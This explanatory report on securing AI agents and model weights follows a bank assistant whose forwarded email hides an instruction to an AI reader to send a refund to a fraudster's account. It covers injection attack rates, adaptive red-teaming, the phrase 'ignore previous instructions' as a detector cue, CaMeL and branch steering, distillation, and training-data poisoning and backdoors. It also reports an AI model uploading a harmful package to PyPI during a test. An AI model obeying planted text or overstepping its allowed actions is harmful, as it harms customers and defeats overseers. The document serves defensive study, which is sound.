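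Suppose the bank lets its assistant read emailed complaints. A customer writes that a shop has charged her £30 twice, and she forwards the shop's reply. A dishonest employee at the shop has added a sentence to that reply asking any AI assistant that reads it to send a larger refund to his own account. The customer doesn't notice the sentence, and she asks the assistant in the bank's app to sort out her complaint.

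The bank or its supplier could intervene at any of these points.

| Stage | Possible defence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the bank | Software removes text that a person couldn't see | Lowers the odds |
| The customer asks for help | Software fixes which actions this request can lead to | Limits the harm |
| The assistant fetches the email | A detector looks for planted instructions | Lowers the odds |
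| The model reads the email | Its training makes it treat the sentence as something to report, not obey | Lowers the odds |
| The model writes a refund command | A classifier judges whether the command looks dangerous | Lowers the odds |
| The bank's software receives the command | Code checks that this customer is entitled to this refund, sends the money only to the card that paid, and holds large sums for staff | Limits the harm |
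| The assistant replies | The app shows the reply only to the customer and loads nothing from outside addresses | Limits the harm |

The employee can reword his sentence to try to beat the defences that lower the odds of the agent obeying it. The other defences work the same way whatever he writes, provided the bank's code is correct.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends checking every tool call against what the signed-in user is authorised to do. This stops the agent from doing anything the user couldn't do herself, but planted text can still trigger an action she is authorised to take but never asked for, such as disputing last month's payment to her landlord.

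### How often planted instructions still work

Developers publish success rates for these attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Attacks collected in advance rarely succeed against the best models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built a benchmark from its public contests with help from British and American government institutes. Anthropic reports results on 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios, in which the attacker tries to make the agent leak or destroy data, take over a system or make a payment. With 15 attempts at a scenario, an attacker would succeed against Fable 5.1 about 1.0% of the time. The rate was 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen and 0.0% for agents that call tools, as the bank's assistant does.

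OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for Astra on a set of almost the same size, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are only roughly comparable because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its injection detectors. Anthropic's other classifiers also sent nearly a quarter of the Fable 5.1 runs to an older model. Both cards date from September, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

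Scores on a fixed set of attacks also go out of date. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models get almost perfect scores on them. When testers add new attacks, scores can get worse again. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Anthropic's Opus 5 on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Anthropic's results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, though other details of the test had also changed.

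Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, so it also uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. The table compares the results with those from the fixed test. The probes are detectors that inspect each tool's output before the model acts on it.

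| Model | Fixed test: success within 15 attempts | Shade, no probes: successful attempts | Shade, no probes: scenarios broken | Shade, with probes: successful attempts | Shade, with probes: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |

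Somebody choosing a model by the fixed test would pick Fable 5.1, but Shade's attacks succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. The probes helped every model a lot, but Shade still succeeded in at least a quarter of the scenarios.

The averages also don't show how much the results vary between scenarios. If every attempt against Fable 5.1 with probes had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would break about 98% of scenarios. Shade broke 45%, so some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others. The bank can't tell from the card whether its own assistant is more like the easy scenarios or the hard ones.

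Anthropic describes Shade's advantages as deliberately generous. A real attacker seldom gets to practise on the exact system, and 200 attempts might attract attention. But Shade had learned from older models and didn't adapt to the new ones, so an attacker who adapted to Fable 5.1 might do better.

That is also a reason for caution about the year's most impressive result. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In its September browser tests, Anthropic tested newer models with attacks developed against Opus 4.7. If the earlier 129-scenario test used the same method, its result shows that old attacks no longer work, which is useful to know but far from proof that Opus 5 is immune.

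Repeated attempts help attackers most where a model is already weak. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6, released in February, operated a computer screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

### Why detectors do worse against people who adapt

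A detector learns what the attacks in its training data have in common, such as a commanding tone, a claim to be the system's owner, or a phrase like "ignore previous instructions". An attacker can change all of these and still pursue the same goal. If he can see whether each attempt worked, he can learn from every failure, while the detector stays the same until someone retrains it. In the email case, the employee could make his sentence read like an ordinary note about refund procedure, and a detector strict enough to catch it would also block many genuine complaints.

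*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared detectors based on word patterns, meaning, prompt structure and neural networks. The neural networks did best overall, but no detector was best in every setting. A simple word-based detector stayed competitive on a test full of harmless prompts that looked like attacks.

Akinrele and Gowda also warn that a detector can do well on a benchmark that measures how well it ranks attacks above harmless text, yet score many attacks just below the threshold a bank would need to keep false alarms rare. Before buying a detector, the bank should set the threshold using its own customers' emails and count how many new attacks get through.

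Anthropic combines two detectors in Claude Code. Probes check incoming data, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. But a planted instruction could easily get past both by resembling routine business.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk, and its 2026 advice assumes that planted instructions will eventually get through. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP wants designers to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. OWASP recommends fewer and simpler tools and narrower permissions to keep agents from having too much power.

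All three would help the bank. The complaints assistant doesn't need a tool for changing addresses, so the bank can remove it. A refund tool that accepts any amount and any account number is too flexible. The bank could replace it with one that accepts only the reference number of an existing payment and returns that sum to the card it came from. The command would then have no field for the dishonest employee's account number. Finally, the assistant should have permission to read only the signed-in customer's records.

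These limits are easier to reason about than detection rates. If n emails contain planted instructions, a share p of them succeed, and each success costs the bank L, the expected loss is n × p × L. Cutting either p or L to a tenth cuts the expected loss to a tenth. But p can jump towards 1 if an attacker finds wording that works reliably, while the refund software still limits L. With a £50 limit, 1,000 successful emails could still cost £50,000, so the bank also needs a cap on total automatic refunds per day.

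Human approval for irreversible actions works best when software enforces it. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and gave them a policy on when to ask the user before acting. With the policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Although no attacker caused these mistakes, they show the danger of letting the model decide whether to ask for approval.

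Staff who approve 200 genuine refunds a day will probably skim the next one. The bank can reduce this risk by asking for approval only when the sum is large or something about the refund is unusual. The approval screen should show the payment as it appears in the bank's ledger, because planted text could have influenced the model's summary of it.

Sandboxing means running an agent in an isolated environment, where it can reach only the files and services its job requires. Frontier Model Forum lists it among the established practices for deployers, along with minimal access, monitoring and audit logs. Sophos, a security company, adds isolated credentials and filters on outgoing data. For example, the assistant should never have access to the refund system's password, so that it can't leak it. Its environment should also refuse connections to addresses the bank hasn't approved, so that planted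 instructions can't make the assistant send a customer's records to a stranger's website.

OWASP announced in September that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help organisations enforce limits on an agent while it runs.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

The limits so far restrict what the assistant can do in general, whatever the customer has asked for. CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, ties the assistant's actions to the customer's current request. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison, in which one model plans and acts without seeing outside text, while another reads that text but has no tools.

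For the customer with the duplicate charge, CaMeL would work as follows.

1. The planning model receives her request and a description of the available tools. It has not seen the email.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
4. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the email to the reading model, which returns the requested details and can do nothing else.
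5. The interpreter stores the details as variables. The planning model never sees what they contain.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the bank's rules and either allows or refuses it.

A simplified program might look like this:

```
email    = latest_complaint(customer)
details  = read(email, "shop, date and amount")
payments = find_payments(customer, details)
if len(payments) == 2:
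    refund(payments[1])
```

The program looks for payments that match the email and refunds the second if there are exactly two. Even if the planted sentence completely fools the reading model, it can't add a line that sends money to the employee's account, because the program's structure is fixed before any outside text arrives. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in the same way.

The planted sentence can still do some damage. It might make the reading model return the details of another shop, where the customer deliberately bought the same thing twice, and the program would then refund a purchase she meant to make. Foerster and colleagues call a related attack "branch steering", in which the attacker can't write new steps but can influence which of the existing ones run.

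To deal with manipulated data, CaMeL attaches a record to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes this record as listing the sources the value came from and the people who may read it. When a value is computed from two others, its record lists the sources of both, and only people allowed to read both values may read the result.

In the example, `payments` comes from the bank's ledger, but the program found it using details from the email, so its record lists both sources. A rule could refuse any refund that depends on an outsider's text. That would also block the honest refund, so after a refusal the bank might show the customer the payment and ask her to confirm it. Another rule could stop the assistant from sending her transactions to the shop, because the shop is not on the list of permitted readers.

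### How well CaMeL works

AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals in four settings, including banking. CaMeL's original evaluation on this test found it much more secure than marking outside text as data, repeating the user's request after that text, or restricting the available tools. CaMeL also reduced the agent's usefulness comparatively little.

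The most informative recent figures come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the AgentDojo benchmark to systems in which a coordinating agent assigns jobs to specialised agents. Across 949 attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9% succeeded with no added defence and 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL.

Most of that improvement came from two older models. The attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test could not show whether CaMeL made it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this result as general resistance, because attackers who adapt have broken every leading model in large contests. The case for CaMeL therefore rests more on how it works than on these averages. *The Framing Gap* (2026) offers some support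 from tests on one small model. Attackers still extracted a secret in 32.5% of cases against a trained defence, but isolation like CaMeL's closed the gap.

The 0.2% came from a flaw in how the agents communicated. Suppose one agent at the bank reads complaints and another issues refunds, and both use CaMeL. If the complaints agent pastes text from an email into its request to the refunds agent, the refunds agent's planner treats the whole request as trusted, including the outside text, even though neither agent broke its own rules.

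Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that some request can cause this in any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source, if agents can freely pass on what their tools return. To prevent this, they give agents one channel for instructions, from which the interpreter blocks all tool output, and another for data, which the receiving planner can use but not see. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded.

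The guarantee has limits. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any rules about data, so their results don't show how well a bank would write such rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also finds a small gap in CaMeL's record-keeping. When a program tests a secret and skips a branch as a result, CaMeL doesn't mark what follows as depending on the secret, so an observer may learn one bit of it, a leak that many systems of this kind tolerate.

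### Tasks that CaMeL gives up

CaMeL can't handle a request whose steps are in the outside text. If a customer says "do what my accountant asks in this email", the assistant would have to take instructions from the email, which CaMeL prevents. FIDES, a related design that plans one step at a time but hides tool outputs from the planner, has the same limitation.

CaMeL also performs worse when a task is hard to predict. On a benchmark of multi-step professional work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, perhaps because better planners predict more of what can happen. Their two-channel version lowered success by another 3.2 points on average. They also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, since the planner writes its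 program before it sees any output.

Operating a computer by its screen is harder still, because an agent normally looks at the screen before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write responses in advance to everything it thought might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. Plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than 4 branches on AgentDojo. Even so, this version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

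It also left the agent open to branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to click through to the attacker's site. The agent was still following its plan, which included dismissing cookie notices. Rules about data are little help here, because the same click command might close a window or approve a payment, depending on where it lands.

These drawbacks may help explain why so few products use the design. Sophos writes that no mainstream agent product has adopted it, naming Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI among others. Sophos concludes that security teams should focus on containment outside the model, which companies can put in place now.

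### Simpler designs and the Rule of Two

Companies have options besides CaMeL and an unrestricted agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes six designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
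|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request that isn't on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent settles its steps before reading outside text | Changing course after learning something new |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a short answer in a fixed format | Details that don't fit the format |
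| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text without tools | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps it can't foresee |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text the model no longer needs, such as the user's original wording | Follow-up answers that depend on that text |

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is a quick way to decide when an agent needs such a design. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, can reach private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent should have no more than two in a single session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place.

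The bank's complaints assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' text, sees account records and issues refunds. The bank could remove its power to act by having it draft refunds for staff to approve. Or the bank could keep strangers' text from reaching it by asking customers to choose the disputed payment from a list in the app.

The rule is easy to remember and apply in a design meeting, but it counts an agent's properties without considering how much harm each could allow. It treats an agent that reads outside text and can see one customer's balance much like one that can see every customer's. An agent with only two of the properties can also do real harm. For example, one that reads strangers' messages and manages a public booking calendar has no access to secrets, but planted text could still make it cancel everybody's appointments.

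The 2026 work mostly makes these ideas more precise. *CaMeLoT* checks a plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events. A bank could use it to require that the assistant look up a payment before refunding it. *The LLMbda Calculus* criticises CaMeL and FIDES as too rigid because they build the split between planner and reader into their architecture.

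### Is the lost usefulness worth it?

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 refund requests a day and CaMeL reduces the share that the assistant can handle by 21.6 percentage points, as it did in the test of professional tasks. Staff would have to handle 216 more requests a day, which would cost £864 at £4 each. With refunds limited to £50, CaMeL would have to prevent more than 17 fraudulent refunds a day to pay for itself. If the same assistant could send business payments of £20,000, preventing one fraudulent payment every 23 days would be enough.

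The calculation leaves out leaked records and lost trust, which could easily matter more than the refunds. It may also overstate the cost, because refunds are much more predictable than the tasks in that test. The bank's engineers could therefore write the five-line program themselves, so no model would need to plan anything. One model would extract the details from the email, and ordinary software would do the rest.

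CaMeL is more attractive where requests vary too much for that and a mistake would be expensive. For example, a fraud analyst's assistant might search many customers' records, read their emails and write to other banks. When the analyst wants it to follow steps in a letter from someone else, a model without tools could turn the letter into a list of proposed actions. Once she has read and approved the list, the planner can treat it as her own request, so the protection then depends on her reading it carefully.

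## How are model weights, training data and outside components protected?

CaMeL, classifiers, account bans and refund limits all depend on the model running on machines that the developer or the bank controls. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without these protections and train away its refusals, though knowledge the developer filtered out of the training data is harder to restore. The developer therefore has to prevent the weights from being stolen.

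### Five levels of security for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, provides the usual scale for rating how well a developer protects model weights. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that the developer could probably stop. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company, the team identified 38 distinct methods of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one.

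| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
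| 5 | The most capable of those organisations on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and running a programme to detect disloyal staff. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the data centre can send out 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy them in under three hours. At one megabyte a second, which is still enough for about 250,000 tokens of text each second, the theft would take more than eleven days, giving staff time to notice it. The limit doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

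Developers don't state their levels publicly, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, could offer only a personal estimate. The speaker also said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops, but that developers would probably come to keep them only in data centres.

Anthropic's risk report from early 2026 uses the company's own labels, ASL-2 and ASL-3. Anthropic intended the ASL-3 protections it introduced in 2025 to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. RAND's level 3 is roughly equivalent, but also covers the insiders who are hardest to stop. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model partly to improve security.

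Nobody appears to have reached level 5. Members of the RAND team have called for a rapid national effort to reach it in an essay for IFP, an American think tank. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for data centres that still allow researchers to work.

A rival may not need the weights if it can learn how to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to research secrets, which are spread across code, messages and people's memories. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them, so a limit on outgoing data would do little to protect them.

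### An engineer and a recorder

On 9 October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Officials believe the engineer wanted to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September, two days after the engineer allegedly installed it. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

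If the accusation is true, even excellent protection for the weights would not have helped. The evidence came from ordinary physical security. *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Justice Department's announcement, describes camera footage of the engineer near a room the engineer had no authority to enter. Prosecutors also allege that the engineer asked a productivity tool about the company's meeting rooms and calendars, though the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. Any company that gives its staff an assistant with access to everyone's calendar should log such questions, and probably shouldn't let every employee find out where the executives meet.

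### A way in through suppliers

Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for weaknesses at Anthropic under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. On 26 October, Cathedral announced that the agents had found ways into internal systems in less than 12 hours. They got in through sales, personnel and IT software from other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, as described in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

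Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, which held some customers' contact details and basic account records. It said the researchers never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. The company also told reporters that the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). That is consistent with Cathedral's figure of 12 hours if the count began when the agents turned to the suppliers.

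The two companies disagree about how much the result matters. Cathedral calls it a wake-up call about weak defences around vital technology. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and leaving out part of what it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its data access to a minimum. Both have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic sells a product that customers must trust.

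Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the *Washington Post*. He thought the problem was significant and common to many companies, but he also thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access that day. It then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their fixes.

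The barriers between the business systems and the weights seem to have held. But RAND would expect Slack messages about advanced models to contain research secrets, so "no weights were reached" is less reassuring than it sounds.

Suppliers can also leave a gap without anyone breaking in. Anthropic pays outside workers, through other companies, to rate its models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms these workers used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. A list of every way people reach the model, and the guardrails that run on each, might have exposed it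 sooner.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can't steal a strong model can still imitate it through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers to many prompts and training another model on them. For each prompt x and answer y, training reduces −log q(y | x), where q(y | x) is the probability the new model gives to that answer. The new model learns to respond much like the original without receiving its weights.

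Developers routinely train smaller versions of their own models on the larger models' outputs, a practice called distillation. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee. The evidence comes mainly from the accusers' own records, and it doesn't establish how much of the rivals' ability came from copying.

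This is hard to catch because, by Anthropic's numbers, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, the whole collection would have cost $240,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

A developer can guard against copying by checking customers' identities and looking for groups of accounts that send similar prompts or share payment details. It can withhold the model's detailed reasoning and the probabilities behind each word, which are more useful for training a copy than the answer alone. It can also send suspected copying requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. These defences make copying slower and more expensive, but a developer can't prevent it completely while selling the product, because every useful answer can be used to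 train a copy. Withholding the reasoning also affects honest customers, such as an engineer who may want to read it to find out why an answer is wrong.

Whoever trains the copy can leave out the original's guardrails, such as refusals, and the original developer can't monitor how people use the copy.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also try to change a model by planting documents in the text that a developer will train it on. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of that text, which would protect large models because they are trained on so much of it.

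Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, designed to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a particular phrase.

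They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 after the phrase meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the effect had depended on that percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the effect of 250 on the smallest.

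The team found the same pattern when it trained existing models further. In those tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The 250 documents made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, but the study did not show that they could make a commercial assistant steal data. More complicated behaviour may take more documents. The largest model was small by current commercial standards, and the models trained from scratch did not go through the later training that produces a finished assistant. In a related test, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

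The experiment also began with the documents already in the training set. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting documents into the set, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the model afterwards. That difficulty is only partly reassuring, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

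In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of small models, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With the most effective version of the attack, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with only 10.5% for another version. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a normal evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

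That attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. It still had some effect at 500,000 tokens, but the main result required far more. The largest agent had only 4 billion weights. The attack was more successful on larger models, which is worrying, but three small models are weak evidence of what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

Clean training can work better in other cases. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one round of clean training switched off a backdoor planted during an earlier round of fine-tuning. The same general method barely affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor. One possible explanation is that the later training taught models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposed the first backdoor but had little to do with Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which ran a command.

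A developer can record where its data came from, remove suspicious batches and keep fixed copies so that nobody can change a document after it has been checked. The bank faces the same problem on a smaller scale if it trains a model on customer-service records, because customers wrote half of them. A few hundred messages from one group of accounts could be enough to affect the model. The bank should limit how many examples any customer can contribute and have staff read a sample.

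### Checking what the bank brings in

Few banks train models, but all of them install components made by others. Public software registries accept contributions from almost anyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in 2026 an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the main Python registry, during a security test that was mistakenly connected to the internet.

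Connectors need particular care because they hold the credentials that let an assistant reach other systems. Many use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the protocol, including a way past security checks in a product from Amazon Web Services. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws that the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed in late November. The flaws are in particular products, so the bank needs to know which of those products it runs.

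An inventory makes that question answerable within minutes. The bank's might include the following.

| Component | What the bank records | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rented model | Supplier and exact version | Test results after every change of version |
| Downloaded model | Source, version and file fingerprint | A match with the publisher's fingerprint, and a file format that can't run code when it loads |
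| Connector or plug-in | Maker, version, permissions and credentials | Known flaws, and tools that the assistant doesn't need |
| Software library | Version, and the other libraries it brings with it | Known flaws, and unexpected changes in a new release |
| Training records | Origin and date of collection | Unusual numbers of examples from one source |

A file fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the code. A match with the publisher's code proves that the bank has the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest or that nobody poisoned the training data. The bank should therefore test a downloaded model in an isolated environment with no real customer records, and strictly limit the tools it can use even if it passes.

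### Models that anyone can download

Theft is not a concern for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights, but users can undo even some of the protections put in place before training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a biology model whose developers left human-infecting viruses out of its training data. Other researchers later trained the model on such viruses and gave it a modest ability to work with them.

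A bank that runs an open-weight model can keep customers' records on its own machines, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. But it also has no supplier to run classifiers on the traffic, investigate strange accounts or call about a stolen key, so it has to provide its own classifier, monitoring and staff to answer alerts. It should include their cost when it compares prices.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies have adopted them because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called this adoption a security risk, the news site The Record reported. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

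The poisoning research makes the chairs' argument reasonable, because ordinary tests can't rule out a backdoor. A hostile developer could also plant one far more easily than an outsider using 250 web pages. But a downloaded model can't send data to China without a tool or a network connection, and the company running it controls both. With a Chinese company's online service, the prompts do go to that company's servers.

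A ban would also have drawbacks for security. When its usual model refused to help investigate the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. American open-weight models could do this work if they were good enough, and the chairs want the country to build more of them.

For the bank, the model's origin matters less than what the model can access and do. A Chinese model that sorts complaints on an isolated server is a smaller risk than an American one that can issue payments without a limit. The bank should still design its software so that either model can be replaced within days, in case someone finds a backdoor or the law changes.

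## How are AI systems checked for vulnerabilities, and what does a passed test show?

A bank that can replace its model within days also needs to be able to check the new one that quickly. The main method is red teaming, in which authorised testers try to make a system fail so that its defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a test in which every attack fails is harder to interpret, because the result depends on what the testers tried and how well they graded the answers.

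### Checking the bank's assistant

The bank starts by writing down what it is testing, who might attack it and what counts as a failure. It should test the whole assistant, including the system prompt and the refund software, because a model can behave differently in different products. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat service, the model handled harmful requests better with safety instructions in the system prompt, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

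The threat model describes what each attacker controls and can see. A stranger can send the complaints assistant hundreds of emails but never sees its replies, while a customer sees every reply and can adjust the next message. The bank might count it as a failure if the assistant issues a refund that isn't owed, shows a customer someone else's records or reveals which transfers trigger a fraud check.

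Whether an answer counts as a failure depends on the product. Anthropic classes much of a security tester's ordinary work, such as developing exploits, as "high-risk dual use", and expected Fable 5 to block it. A working exploit would therefore count as a failure for Fable 5, but a vetted Mythos user might be entitled to one.

The bank could write a test set of 300 attack messages and 300 honest complaints that resemble them. It needs the honest complaints because an assistant that refused everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. It should also hide a third of the attacks from the engineers who fix the assistant, or they may block only the particular messages in the test and leave the underlying weakness.

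Software then sends each message several times, since a model's answers vary. At 3p a run, sending 600 messages five times each costs £90. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes free testing tools. According to AISI, its Inspect framework runs tests on language models, and optstop ends a test once the estimates are precise enough. The bank can have another model write new versions of the attacks, although that model may refuse. Anthropic, for example, included red teaming in its list of work for Fable 5 to block.

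Automated attacks are mostly variations on ones somebody has already thought of. A person can notice that the assistant is easier to fool with forwarded emails than with new ones, and design further attacks around that. The bank could give an engineer and a fraud investigator two days each with a copy of the assistant. The investigator may know nothing about jailbreaks but will know how people lie to get refunds. An outside tester could then spend a few days looking for what they missed.

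Grading is easy when the failure is an action, because the bank can check the copy's ledger for refunds that shouldn't be there. Text is harder to grade. If a model grades the text, staff should check a sample of its verdicts, including answers it marked as safe, because those will include any attacks it missed.

After a repair, the bank reruns all its tests, including the honest complaints and the hidden attacks, and adds new variations on the attacks that worked. OpenAI similarly tested GPT-6 Astra against previously discovered jailbreaks and new rounds of automated attacks. Changing the model also calls for a retest, even if the new model is stronger overall. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted authorisation claims it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

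### What zero successes can prove

Suppose the bank sends 1,000 different attack emails and none succeeds. If each had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The bank can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate for such emails is below 0.3%, though it may not be zero.

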